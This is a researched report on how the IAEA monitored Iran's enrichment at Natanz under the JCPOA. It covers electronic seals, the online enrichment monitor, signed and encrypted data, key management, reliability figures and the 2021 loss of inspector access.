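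An EOSS is a small box attached to a loop of optical fibre. To seal a door, an inspector passes the fibre through fittings on the door and its frame, then connects both ends to the box. A laser in the box sends a pulse of light into one end about every 125 milliseconds, and the electronics check that it comes out of the other. If someone disconnects or cuts the fibre, the light no longer arrives, and the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stays open. When the IAEA published the handbook, it knew of no way to interrupt and repair the fibre between two pulses.

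The fibre can be more than 1,000 metres long, enough to run through the lids of a row of containers. Light covers that distance in about five microseconds, so a long loop does not slow the check.

The casing protects the log. Small switches detect if anyone opens the casing, and a foil of very fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. The seal's memory also holds secret keys, which it uses to encrypt its data, to prove that the data came from it and to check that commands come from an authorised user. If the electronics detect tampering, they erase the keys, and the seal becomes permanently unusable. An intruder might destroy the record of an opening this way, but could not replace it with one that showed no opening, and inspectors would find that the seal no longer worked.

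Inspectors can read the log by connecting a dedicated reader to the seal. They can also link up to 32 seals in a chain and read them all through one connection, which suits a storeroom with many doors or containers. The handbook describes a radio seal, the T-1, which sends its data to a nearby receiver without a cable.

### What the log can and cannot show

An entry in the log shows that the loop was open between two times, but not who opened it or why. A permitted visit, a theft and a forklift accident could all produce the same entry, so inspectors have to compare the log with the operator's explanation and, if possible, with pictures. The camera system that the agency began to introduce in 2012 can start recording when it receives a signal from an electronic seal.

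An electronic seal would have been useful on the door of Hall B, the centrifuge store at Natanz. If staff had made a separate trip for each of the 97 IR-1s that Iran withdrew in about three months, the seal would have logged about one opening a day. Inspectors could have matched these openings against the centrifuge failures they had confirmed and asked about any left over. The IAEA also lets an operator's staff attach an EOSS, as long as inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it, so nobody from the agency would have had to be there each time the door closed.

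Inspectors learn of an opening only when they read the seal's log. If they read it every 30 days, an opening goes unnoticed for 15 days on average and for up to 30. A precise timestamp helps them reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't shorten the delay. With daily access to Natanz and seals that could transmit data to them within the site, inspectors could have cut the delay to a day or less.

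### Batteries, memory and ageing designs

Two lithium AA cells power an EOSS for about two years. They sit in an outer compartment, where IAEA staff can replace them without disturbing the protected electronics. A long-term installation can use external power instead. An internal emergency battery lasts about ten years and ensures that the seal can still erase its keys if someone tampers with it. Inspectors should not rely on this battery to keep the log going after the main batteries run out.

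The handbook gives no figure for how many openings an EOSS can store. At the rate of withdrawals from Hall B, one opening for each centrifuge would come to about 390 a year, or nearly 800 over the life of the main batteries. Each entry is only a few numbers, so even a small memory chip could hold them all. A faulty connection that opened and closed the loop hundreds of times a day would create far more entries and might fill the memory.

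New equipment has to pass tests for heat, humidity, vibration, shock and electromagnetic interference, among other things, before the IAEA authorises it. These tests show whether a seal survives ordinary use. The agency also has an independent organisation look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises, to find out whether the seal would survive a deliberate attack. Independence matters because a seal's designers are likely to test it against the attacks they had in mind when designing it.

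The replacement for EOSS, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), went through the same process. The IAEA began field tests in 2020 at sites in Lithuania and Canada, and the seal passed its radiation, electromagnetic and environmental tests. But laboratory tests had found faults in its software and hardware. The agency's engineers corrected these, then had to wait for an outside assessment before finishing the work. At the start of 2022, the agency expected to submit the AUAS for authorisation within three months and to begin replacing EOSS by the end of 2023.

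By then, the agency was calling EOSS "obsolete". In 2011, it had presented EOSS as the more secure replacement for VACOSS, which the manufacturer no longer supported. Smartt, Brotz and colleagues examined how ageing affects EOSS in Germany, where seals are needed while a reactor operates and while staff remove its spent fuel and dismantle the plant, which can take decades. A seal may become easier to defeat as tools improve, so a 15-year agreement has to let inspectors replace the seals as well as their batteries.

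Where material is difficult to reach, the IAEA often covers each likely route with two different kinds of device, such as a seal and a camera. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of missing an opening. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000. If both depend on the same power supply, that chance could be much closer to 1 in 100. The agency therefore requires that no single fault or method of tampering affect both.

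### Seals on the monitor itself

Inspectors also needed evidence that nobody had interfered with the enrichment monitor (OLEM) between their visits. The IAEA's announcement of the monitor describes several layers of protection. Special tubing joins the sealed boxes that hold the detector and sensors, presumably to protect the cables between them. The computer that calculates and stores the results is in a sealed central cabinet and encrypts the data before sending them on.

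The IAEA also used a special paint that reveals attempts to tamper with the system. A seal on a lid shows whether someone has opened the lid, but not whether they got in through another side of the enclosure. To check that nobody has cut open a larger container and welded it shut again, the agency can scan part of its surface with a laser and compare the cracks, dents and weld marks with an earlier scan.

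Checking all these surfaces takes time, and the agency has hundreds of equipment cabinets around the world. In 2022, it planned to work with Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States to test whether a small radar could detect an intrusion into a cabinet or a small room. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still asks governments and other partners for help in quickly detecting breaches of unattended equipment, such as breaches of conduits, the tubes that carry cables. It also asks for more secure and efficient ways to seal containers.

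Even a perfect enclosure protects a signal only after the signal enters it. If an OLEM takes its pressure reading from the operator's gauge, the IAEA's seals can show that nobody has altered the reading inside the agency's equipment, but not that the gauge was right. To check the gauge, inspectors need a laboratory sample or a second instrument.

### The machines from Karaj

In April 2022, the IAEA used seals to determine whether Iran was running machines that make centrifuge parts. Iran had kept the machines in a workshop at Karaj, where they produced rotor tubes (the spinning part of a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints between rotor sections). On 4 April, Iran told the agency that it had moved all of them to Natanz. Inspectors went there the same day and found every machine still under IAEA seal. The IAEA reported that the machines "therefore, were not operating".

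That inference is reasonable, but it depends on several conditions:

- **The seals were genuine and undamaged.** Inspectors had to confirm that these were the seals the agency had attached, and that the wires or fibres were intact.
- **The machines could not run while sealed.** A seal has to hold shut or immobilise something that must open or move before a machine can work. A seal that merely identified the machine would show nothing about its use.
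- **There was no way round the seal.** If staff could reach the working parts or restore the power by another route, an intact seal would be compatible with a running machine.
- **The seals had been in place throughout.** They are evidence only for the time since inspectors attached them.
- **The list of machines was complete.** Seals on the machines from Karaj reveal nothing about machines elsewhere that could make the same parts.

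The agency's two-page report does not specify the type of seal, or when and how inspectors attached the seals to the machines. The inspectors were well placed to judge the second and third conditions, which are matters of engineering, and the agency would have had little reason to seal the machines in a way that let them run. The first condition is harder to assess from outside. If the seals were metal caps, the inspectors could examine them at Natanz on 4 April, but the agency could fully compare them with its images only after they had been removed and taken to Vienna.

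The seals also did not stop Iran from moving the machines. A seal attached to a machine travels with it, so it can show that nobody has used the machine but not where the machine has been. A seal on the workshop door would have shown that someone had opened the workshop, but not whether anyone then used the machines. The choice between them depends on what inspectors are trying to rule out. An intact seal also shows that equipment has not run only if the equipment has to be opened or moved to operate, and an AI chip can run inside a locked cabinet.

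Seals were no longer enough once Iran wanted to use the machines. On 9 April, it asked the IAEA to install cameras at the new location. Inspectors finished installing them on 12 April and only then removed the seals, so either seals or cameras covered the machines throughout. Iran said that day that it would use the machines to make rotor tubes and bellows, and they were due to start on 13 April. From then on, the evidence would be in the cameras' recordings, which the IAEA expected to receive only if Iran resumed its JCPOA commitments.

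## Where did the readings go, and how were they protected from forgery?

Under the JCPOA, data from the enrichment monitor and the electronic seals were to go to IAEA offices inside Iran's nuclear sites. The deal did not provide for a live feed to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. The rule is in paragraph 67.1 of the deal's first annex, which the UN Security Council attached to its resolution. Iran agreed to permit online enrichment measurement and electronic seals that communicate their status "within nuclear sites" to inspectors. It also agreed to help the IAEA automatically collect its instruments' recordings and send them to "IAEA working space in individual nuclear sites".

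The paragraph's sentence about recordings names a destination, and Iran had not agreed to any other. The Belfer Center's *Inspections and Monitoring* therefore concludes that the IAEA could not send the data directly to Vienna. That is the more natural reading, although the paragraph doesn't expressly forbid sending data there. It also allows other "modern technologies" that fit accepted IAEA practice, and the agency was already sending data to headquarters from some other countries. The chapter predates the deal's implementation, so it is evidence of what the text meant but not of how engineers later connected the equipment.

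In the rest of paragraph 67, Iran agreed to issue long-term visas to inspectors, provide working space where they could keep equipment, and accept a pool of 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA would have the data as soon as the readings reached the office, but the office was on a site that Iran controlled, and inspectors needed Iran's permission to enter the country.

### From the pipe to the inspector

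Public sources document the first part of the data's route at Natanz fairly well. The later steps are partly inference.

| Step | What happened | Evidence for Natanz |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe to collection node | A detector counted gamma rays, and sensors measured pressure and temperature | Documented |
| Node to cabinet | The measurements went to a computer in a sealed cabinet on the site | Documented |
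| Cabinet to IAEA office | The computer sent encrypted data | The sending is documented, but the destination is inferred from paragraph 67.1 |
| Office to inspector | An inspector checked the enrichment level | The IAEA said inspectors could do this on the site, but not in which room |
| Inspector to Vienna | Inspectors passed on their findings | Inferred |

The collection node is the unit at the pipe. Lebrun and colleagues reported in 2016 that the IAEA had installed several nodes in its first deployment. Because the monitor was first used at Natanz that January, most or all of them were probably there, as parts of a single system.

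The NNSA (2016) says the node calculated the enrichment level, while the IAEA says the computer in the cabinet did. Perhaps the node produced a first result and the computer refined it. Whether the system also kept the original spectra matters more to inspectors, because they could use them to redo the calculation if they suspected an error in the correction for deposits.

The general design of the OLEM included more features than the system described for Iran. Younkin and colleagues proposed a network of nodes on the feed, product and tails pipes, with spare capacity in case part of it failed. The network included a gateway for EOSS electronic seals, so the seals' reports could travel by the same route as the enrichment readings. A related Oak Ridge paper, *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, proposed a common secure communication system for instruments that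 inspectors monitor remotely. These papers don't show which of these features the IAEA installed at Natanz.

The readings were small enough to send to Vienna. If a ten-minute spectrum has 1,024 channels of four bytes each, it takes up about 4 kilobytes. One detector would then produce 144 spectra a day, or about 0.6 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. The restriction of readings to on-site offices was therefore almost certainly political.

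Paragraph 67.1 did not bar inspectors from telling headquarters what the monitor had measured. The Security Council had asked the IAEA's Director General for regular updates on Iran's compliance, and he could hardly have provided them if the results had stayed at Natanz. It is less clear whether inspectors took complete recordings to Vienna or only the results.

### What "real time" meant

Two IAEA statements from 2016 could give the impression that Vienna had a live feed. In its announcement of the monitor, the agency wrote that the computer "transmits encrypted data" but did not name a recipient. The computer could equally have been sending the data to an office elsewhere on the same site.

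The other statement is in the IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016), which reports that "remote surveillance systems" were sending the agency 25% more images and nuclear data a day than before the JCPOA took effect. The figure seems to come from the chart beside the article. Compared with the period before 2014, daily images had risen by just over 52% under the interim agreement and just over 90% under the JCPOA. Since 1.90 divided by 1.52 is 1.25, the 25% probably mainly counts camera images. The article doesn't specify whether the images went to Vienna or to an IAEA office in Iran, so it is weak evidence against the plain wording of the deal.

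The IAEA also described the change at Natanz as going "from three weeks to real-time monitoring". Press reports that used the term "real-time" were right about the instrument, which produced results on the spot, whereas samples had to be shipped to Austria. But how soon a person learned of a change in enrichment depended on when someone looked at the results.

If staff at Natanz had raised the enrichment level at 2 p.m. on a Monday, the monitor, with ten-minute spectra and an average every two hours, could have shown a large change by 4 p.m. An inspector working in the on-site office might have seen it then. If the next inspector arrived at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the delay would have been 20 hours, and staff in Vienna would have learned of the change only when the inspector called. Waiting three weeks for a laboratory result would have taken about 25 times as long.

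Data can reach headquarters within seconds, but the response may still be slow because someone has to review them. As of 2025, the IAEA was still developing a Near Real Time System to automate more of the analysis for a spent-fuel site in Finland and two facilities in Japan, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### How a monitor signs its readings

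The cables at Natanz ran through a plant whose operator might have wanted to change the readings. In *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues, who worked on monitoring devices at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treat a facility's operator as an adversary. They do so even if the inspectors own the network equipment, because it is in the operator's building.

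Inspectors need data authentication, which is proof that a reading came from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered it. The usual method is a digital signature. The instrument first calculates a hash, a short number derived from the message. Changing "3.67%" to "3.66%" in the message produces a completely different hash. The instrument then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number stored inside the instrument, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to make a new one.

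RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how this is possible. Multiplying two prime numbers, 3 and 11, gives 33. The public key consists of 33 and a second number, here also 3, and the private key is 7. Calculating the 7 depends on knowing the two primes, because 3 × 7, or 21, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20.

If the hash of a reading is 4, the instrument raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

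4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. To check it, the inspector's computer raises 16 to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The result is 4, which matches the hash of the reading. If someone had changed the reading so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key, but real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits. Coram and colleagues estimated that even the most powerful computers would need decades to derive a private key from a public one.

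Sandia's first generation of devices used a simpler method, in which the instrument and the inspectors share one secret key. This needs less computing power, which helps a seal that must run on batteries for years. It also allows simpler electronics, which a suspicious inspector can more easily examine for hidden features. But anyone who can check a message can also forge one. If Iran had asked to check the monitor's messages itself, the IAEA could safely have given it a public key, but not a shared secret key.

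Encryption, by contrast, is meant to stop others from reading the message. Whether it also protects against changes depends on the cipher. Coram and colleagues say it does, because an altered message turns into obvious nonsense when the inspectors decrypt it. But with some common ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips only the corresponding bit of the reading, so someone who knows the format could change a digit without the key. Inspectors therefore need signatures as well as encryption.

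The readings were hidden from the plant's operator because an operator who could see them could experiment with small changes and learn which ones the monitor picked up.

### Who holds the keys

Inspectors can trust a signature only if they have the monitor's real public key. Suppose a newly installed monitor sends its public key over a cable in the operator's building, and the operator intercepts it and substitutes its own. The operator can then replace genuine readings with false ones and sign them with its own private key. The signatures will pass because the inspectors are checking them against the operator's public key. Coram and colleagues found that Sandia's second generation of devices was vulnerable to this kind of attack, called a man-in-the-middle attack. The operator would also have needed the separate encryption key, which made the attack much harder but not impossible.

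One solution is for inspectors to collect the public key from the instrument in person. This would have been easy at Natanz, where IAEA staff installed the monitor themselves. It is less practical for thousands of devices around the world, so Sandia's third generation used a separate device, controlled by the inspectors, to sign each instrument's public key in a secure place. The instrument can then send its key over an untrusted network with that signature, which the operator can't forge.

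The fourth generation also creates new encryption keys over the network and can replace them at any time. Someone who records all the encrypted traffic and steals the instrument's permanent key years later still can't read the old messages. Sandia planned for all its monitoring devices to work this way by the end of 2016.

Private keys need physical protection too. Like EOSS seals, Sandia's devices destroy their keys if they detect an attempt to open the device. They then switch to a default key, from which inspectors can tell that someone may have tampered with the device. Less has been published about the OLEM. Lebrun and colleagues write that the field systems followed the IAEA's standard approach to data security, but this does not establish which signature scheme the monitor at Natanz used or who held its keys.

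### Old readings and missing readings

A signature does not stop an operator from sending a genuine reading twice. The operator could record Monday's signed messages, which show 3.67% enrichment, and resend them on Tuesday while the plant produces gas enriched to 20%. To prevent this, the instrument can include the date, time and a serial number in each message before signing it. The inspectors' computer would then reject Monday's messages on Tuesday.

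Reliable timestamps require a clock that the operator can't reset. If the instrument took the time from the plant's network, the operator could set that time back a day and produce a misleading record with valid signatures. An internal clock avoids this but slowly drifts. An error of 20 parts per million, typical of a cheap quartz clock, adds up to about ten minutes a year. That is harmless when matching an enrichment reading to a day's production, but it could confuse comparisons between a seal's log and camera images taken seconds apart.

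Inspectors can also use serial numbers to detect missing messages. If the monitor sends one every ten minutes and the numbers jump from 5,000 to 5,145, a whole day's messages are missing. The inspectors would know about the gap, but not what happened during it. The computer at Natanz stored its results as well as sending them, so a broken cable between the cabinet and the office would not necessarily have lost any data permanently.

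### A genuine signature on a false reading

Even if all of this works, the signature proves only that a particular instrument produced a particular number, not that the number describes the gas in the pipe. In the earlier example, where the operator's pressure gauge reads 23% too high, the monitor would put a valid signature on the false result of 3.67%.

Faking the same result through the temperature reading would be much harder. The calculated enrichment is proportional to the temperature in kelvin, so to make 4.5% look like 3.67%, the operator would have to make a sensor at 27 °C report about −28 °C, which any inspector would notice. Pressure in the header pipe normally rises and falls several-fold as cylinders fill, so a reading that is 23% too high would not stand out. Simple plausibility checks can therefore detect some false inputs that no signature could, but they do little to protect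 the pressure reading, which needs protection most.

Engineers can reduce the problem by starting authentication closer to the sensor. Younkin and colleagues proposed using the OLEM's network to obtain authenticated pressure readings. *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Joint Use Safeguards Applications* (Poland, Drayer and colleagues, 2013) describes a device for instruments that the operator and the IAEA share. It lets several parties use the same data while protecting the interests of both sides. The first tests used a scale for weighing nuclear material.

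With such a device, an operator could no longer change the signal on its way to the IAEA's computer without being detected. The operator could still miscalibrate the gauge or put something extra on the scale. Detecting this requires an independent check, such as putting a known weight on the scale.

### How the IAEA collects data in other countries

Elsewhere, the IAEA often uses remote data transmission, in which unattended equipment at nuclear facilities sends data to the agency's headquarters or regional offices. According to its annual report for 2024, the IAEA received 1,927 such data streams from 167 facilities in 32 states, not counting Taiwan.

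The 167 facilities with remote transmission were a minority of the 1,388 nuclear facilities and other locations the IAEA had under safeguards, though many of those other locations hold little nuclear material and may not need constant monitoring. A better comparison is with the 231 facilities where the agency had cameras in use or ready for use. At most 167 of these had remote transmission, so at least 64 did not. Natanz was therefore not unusual in keeping its data on site, although few sites have attracted as much international concern.

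For the IAEA, the main benefit of remote transmission is that inspectors don't have to travel to collect data. Headquarters can also notice sooner when equipment begins to fail. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved the routine use of remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The agency also plans to rely heavily on it at a fuel plant Japan is building.

Remote data collection also helps when inspectors have difficulty reaching a facility. The IAEA credits it, along with other unattended equipment, with helping to maintain continuity of knowledge at such facilities in Ukraine. At a spent fuel store at Chornobyl, the agency's approach relies on unattended monitors that send their data out. A system that stores data only on site can also keep recording when inspectors are absent, but nobody outside can use the data until an inspector gets in.

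### What on-site storage gave Iran

Keeping the data on site helped Iran protect its secrets. Continuous measurements of enrichment, pressure and temperature can reveal how well a plant works and when it breaks down. This information is commercially valuable and could help someone plan an attack or sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm had damaged centrifuges at Natanz several years before the deal, so Iran had good reason to be wary of any new electronic connection to the outside world.

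Encryption would have protected the data from outsiders on its way to Vienna, but it would not have protected Iran from leaks at the IAEA or from an instrument that secretly collected more than the two sides had agreed. An operator can't easily check what an encrypted message contains. The JCPOA required the agency to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets, but that protection depended on the IAEA's conduct. Keeping the recordings at Natanz also gave Iran some physical control over them. Companies with valuable AI models would probably want similar control.

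On-site storage also let Iran withhold data. Iran could not read the encrypted recordings or change them without detection, but it could destroy them or refuse to let inspectors collect them.

A state can also cut a remote link, but it cannot take back data it has already sent. If Iran had disconnected a live feed at noon, the IAEA would have had the readings up to noon and could have noticed the break within minutes. If inspectors had last copied the recordings 30 days earlier and Iran then refused to admit them, the agency would have lost those 30 days of data as well as everything afterwards. This risk was small while inspectors could visit daily, because they never had to leave more than about a day's data behind. It became much larger after February 2021, when Iran began to keep recordings that the IAEA could not see.

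## How well did the equipment work while Iran cooperated?

For the five years before that, inspectors had access to both the instruments and their data. The best public account of the equipment in use covers a few days in July 2019, when Iran openly exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit and the IAEA used the monitors at Natanz to confirm it. Little else is public, and there seem to be no published uptime, failure or false-alarm figures for the equipment in Iran.

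### The breach of July 2019

A year after the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits one at a time, starting with the stockpile. On 1 July 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran had 205 kg of enriched uranium, just over the 202.8 kg limit, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran enriching uranium at 4.5 pct purity, above nuclear deal limit* (2019).

Iran next exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit. On Sunday 7 July, it sent the IAEA updated design information for the main Natanz plant (FEP), which gave the enrichment level of the plant's product as up to 5%. On Monday, Iran added that the plant's operator put the level at "about 4.5%". The same day, inspectors took samples of the product, and the IAEA reported that it had used its online monitors to verify that enrichment was above the limit.

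On Wednesday 10 July, IAEA officials told member states in a closed meeting that the enrichment level was 4.5% and that the stock had reached 213.5 kg. Diplomats told Al Arabiya that the agency had verified both figures on Tuesday, and that the 4.5% came from a sample, not from the monitors. It was unclear whether inspectors had taken that sample on Monday or Tuesday.

### An easy test

Iran had good reason to want the IAEA to confirm the breach. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran was pressing European governments to offset the effect of US sanctions, and that President Hassan Rouhani described the reduced commitments as an attempt to save the deal. An unnoticed breach would not have influenced those governments. Inspectors therefore knew what to look for and roughly what result to expect, and the operator had no motive to falsify a pressure reading.

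The test of accuracy was also easy. If the gas was really at 4.5%, the monitors could have read as much as 18% too low and still shown a breach. That error would be far larger than the 1% the IAEA was aiming for. The agency reported that the level was above the limit but didn't publish the monitors' reading, so outsiders can't compare it with the 4.5% from the sample. The agency may have seen no reason to publish a less precise number when a laboratory result was on its way.

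The monitors provided confirmation within a day of Iran's first notice, while sampling could take three weeks or more. But this time the sample was almost as fast, with a result by Tuesday, which is unusually quick for the agency. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) gives a median of 113 days between collecting a uranium sample and completing the final evaluation report. That figure includes statistical evaluation as well as laboratory work, so it overstates the wait for a first result, but the difference is still very large.

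One possible explanation is that inspectors used COMPUCEA, a transportable system that measures a sample's uranium content with X-rays and its enrichment with gamma rays. Inspectors can use it near the plant instead of shipping every sample to Austria. In August 2020, the IAEA reported that it had deployed two of these systems at two major sites in Iran, but it didn't name the sites or say when the systems arrived. Alternatively, the agency may have flown a sample to its laboratory and analysed it ahead of the others.

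Either way, the monitors probably gave a result only about a day sooner than the sample. When a government announces a change, inspectors know when to take a sample and can treat it as urgent. A continuous monitor is useful mainly for detecting unannounced changes, and there is no public example of the OLEM detecting one.

The rise would also have been harder to interpret if Iran had not declared it, because the first high reading might have looked like an error caused by a change in background radiation. Inspectors would probably have examined the spectra, checked whether someone had moved a cylinder next to the detector, and taken a sample before accusing Iran.

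Some delay would have been tolerable at 2019 enrichment levels. Iran's stock grew by 8.5 kg between 1 and 9 July, or about 1 kg a day. At that rate, Iran would have produced about 22 kg of uranium enriched to the higher level during a three-week delay, roughly a tenth of the stock the deal allowed.

### What 99% reliability means

The published evidence on reliability covers several different kinds of equipment, and most of it is not about Iran.

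| Equipment | Published result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OLEM at Natanz | Confirmed the breach of July 2019 | Uptime, failures, false alarms, recalibration |
| OLEM prototypes at other plants | Field trials by 2014, with more under way in 2016 | The same |
| A related monitor at Capenhurst, England | Error normally below 1%, with some jumps of about 2% | Performance over several years |
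| IAEA unattended systems and electronic seals worldwide | Reliability above 99% in 2019 | Length of outages, results for each country |

The last row, which looks the most reassuring, doesn't show how long outages lasted. In its report for 2019, the IAEA wrote that its cameras, radiation-measuring instruments, unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals had exceeded a target of 99% "availability". A footnote defines availability as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of uses, so an outage counts as one failure whether it lasts an hour or a month. Under the usual definition, the share of time a system is working, 99% would allow up to three and a half days of downtime a year.

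It is also unclear what counts as a "use" of a monitor that runs all year. The agency had 162 unattended monitoring systems in 23 countries at the end of 2019. Together they could have had at most one failure a year and still beaten the target if each system counted as one use, but up to 19 if each monthly data collection counted as a use. Even a serious problem at Natanz might therefore not have been visible in the worldwide average.

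The IAEA reported the 99% figure again for the year to June 2020. That period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the agency postponed some installation and maintenance work, so the equipment apparently tolerated some delay. But the figure describes equipment that still needed a lot of regular attention. In 2019, staff spent 1,133 days in the field installing, maintaining and supporting equipment, not counting travel and rest, up from about 1,004 the year before.

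The figure also doesn't measure whether the readings were correct. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, the presentation on the Capenhurst trial, lists automatic, fast data capture among the monitor's strengths, and jumps in the measured enrichment and slow data evaluation among its weaknesses. A 2% jump would matter at a plant running just below its enrichment limit, but it would hardly have mattered in July 2019, when the enrichment level rose by about 23%.

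### Why there are no figures for Iran

In *Vigorous Verification in Iran*, Hibbs (2016) reports that the IAEA told its member states it must not disclose most of the data from its verification work in Iran. Negotiators told him that Iran would not have accepted the deal without this confidentiality. Although inspectors were beginning to measure enrichment at Natanz continuously, the agency's first report after the deal took effect gave the public fewer enrichment figures than its earlier reports, and Hibbs thought it left unclear whether Iran had consistently kept to the limits.

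Hibbs points out that governments that were party to the deal could get more information from technical briefings and private contacts. The IAEA also presumably has a detailed record of faults. In 2019, it developed software for managing incidents and problems with its safeguards equipment, including a store of known solutions.

We can infer that the monitors were working on 8 July 2019, three and a half years after the agency installed them, and that the agency trusted them enough to report a breach the same day. This is weak evidence about uptime, because a monitor that was out of order one day in four would still have had a 75% chance of working that day.

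Better evidence comes from James Ely, who leads the project to develop the OLEM's successor. When he described the OLEM's weaknesses to PNNL, he mentioned only the deposits and the extra analysis they require. Because he was promoting a replacement, he would have had reason to mention frequent breakdowns too, so the hardware probably held up fairly well.

Uranium deposits in the pipes could have become a problem at Natanz within five years. At the growth rates that Smith and colleagues quote from another plant, a clean pipe would have collected roughly 250 to 450 micrograms of uranium per square centimetre in that time. Scaling down their example of gas at 40 Torr suggests this would have added about 10–18% to the signal from the gas. Without a correction, gas enriched to 3.67% would have appeared to be enriched to about 4.0–4.3%. The Natanz pipes may have behaved differently, and they were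 not new in 2016. But inspectors could not have relied on one calibration for five years.

### How often should a good monitor raise a false alarm?

The IAEA reported no breach of the enrichment limit at Natanz before July 2019, so if the monitors raised any false alarms, the agency resolved them privately. The expected number of false alarms depends on how close to the limit Iran ran the plant.

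Suppose the monitor reports average enrichment every two hours, with a random error of 1% of the reading, and inspectors treat anything above 3.67% as an alarm. If the plant produces gas at 3.5%, the limit is almost five standard deviations away, and a false alarm should occur less than once a century. At 3.6%, the limit is only about two standard deviations away, so about 2.6% of readings would exceed it by chance, causing a false alarm roughly every three days.

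Inspectors could avoid most of these false alarms by setting the alarm at about 3.78%, three standard deviations above the limit. They would then often miss a small breach, such as a rise to 3.7%, but a breach that small would bring Iran hardly any closer to a weapon. Errors from deposits or nearby cylinders are more troublesome because they last for hours. Several high readings in a row might look like a real change in enrichment, and averaging them would not remove the error.

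### Spare parts, batteries and regular visits

When the IAEA announced the OLEM, it said the system had several redundant components and could run on battery power, but did not give the battery life. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Unattended Online Enrichment* describes a wider design with backup power in several places and a "self-healing" network, which can reroute data if one connection fails. A broken cable or a short power cut should therefore not have stopped the measurements. Maintenance was also fairly simple because the OLEM had no radioactive source to replace and its detectors were outside the cascade halls.

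The equipment in Iran still needed servicing about every three months. Technicians have to check batteries, seals and sensors, and cameras produce far more data than the OLEM. Storage space was probably not the reason for servicing the OLEM, since one detector producing 0.6 megabytes a day would generate only about 54 megabytes in three months. The need for these visits became obvious in September 2021, when Iran let the agency service its equipment to prevent what Grossi called "the imminent loss of knowledge", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).

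Between these visits, inspectors at Natanz had to notice faults themselves, because the deal did not provide for a live feed to staff in Vienna. This was practical because the inspectors had daily access.

Iran was still expensive to inspect with the instruments in place. In 2016, only Japan cost the IAEA more to inspect. Hibbs describes a planned task force of 70 professionals, 45 of them inspectors. Inspectors assigned to Iran spent an average of 110 days a year in the field, compared with 80 for inspectors generally. The number of inspections in Iran rose again in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*.

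### Fewer samples and more countries?

There is little public evidence that the OLEM greatly reduced sampling or spread widely to other countries, as the IAEA had planned in 2016.

Worldwide, inspectors collected 453 uranium samples for nuclear accounting in 2018 and 442 in 2019. The fall is small, and these samples come from many kinds of facilities, so it is almost no evidence of how the OLEM affected sampling. In Iran, the IAEA invested in better ways to take and analyse samples. Besides the two COMPUCEA systems, it was working with Iran to test a new method of sampling UF6. It might have done this even if it was taking fewer samples, but it clearly did not expect the monitor to replace sampling.

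The evidence on other countries is slightly better, but vague. In 2016, Lebrun and colleagues reported that prototype trials were continuing at centrifuge plants. In 2020, Tyler described the OLEM as one of the instruments inspectors use at enrichment plants, but didn't name the plants. The 2026 PNNL article mentions only "limited production units" and names no installation except Natanz.

A large expansion of OLEM use should have shown up in the IAEA's statistics, since a modern plant with eight production units might need up to 24 detectors to cover the feed, product and tails of each. Yet the number of unattended systems that measure radiation fell from 147 to 138 in 2019. The IAEA listed two improvements to its unattended systems that year: standard data-collection hardware and a successful test of a prototype for verifying UF6 cylinders. Neither involved new enrichment monitors. The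 agency could still have added a few OLEMs while retiring other systems, and one system may include many detectors.

Commercial secrecy may have slowed the expansion, since the IAEA has to agree with each operator on what an instrument may measure. The known weakness with deposits gave the agency another reason to wait. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes a decommissioned centrifuge plant that the agency and its partners are turning into a test site for verification equipment, with support from the British, Dutch, German and US governments. The agency can now work on both problems there.

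## What happened to the equipment after Iran stopped cooperating?

On 23 February 2021, the IAEA lost access to data from its electronic seals and from the OLEM at Natanz. The instruments kept recording for more than 15 months, and inspectors hoped to read the records later, but Iran then demanded the instruments' removal.

### Recording under seal

In December 2020, Iran's parliament approved a bill to suspend some inspections unless European governments provided relief from oil and banking sanctions by February, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog* (2021). On 15 February, Iran sent its list of the measures it would stop. The IAEA (2021) quotes the list, which included "modern technologies", the agency's long-term presence and the transparency measures related to enrichment.

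On 21 February, Grossi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, agreed that the IAEA's equipment would keep running for up to three months and that Iran would keep the recordings. Iran would hand over the recordings if diplomats reached a deal to lift sanctions. Otherwise, Iran said, it would delete the camera images.

IRNA (2021), Iran's state news agency, reported that under this arrangement only Iran would keep the information and the IAEA would have no access to it, while the IAEA described the data as stored under seal in Iran. Both descriptions can be correct, since Iran held the sealed recordings and could still destroy them.

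The stopgap lasted much longer than three months, though its continuation was never assured. In May, the two sides extended it to 24 June. Grossi asked Iran on 17 June what would happen after that date, and on 25 June the IAEA reported that he had received no reply. The equipment stayed in place, and Iran kept letting technicians service it about every three months, with the new data sealed unread at each visit.

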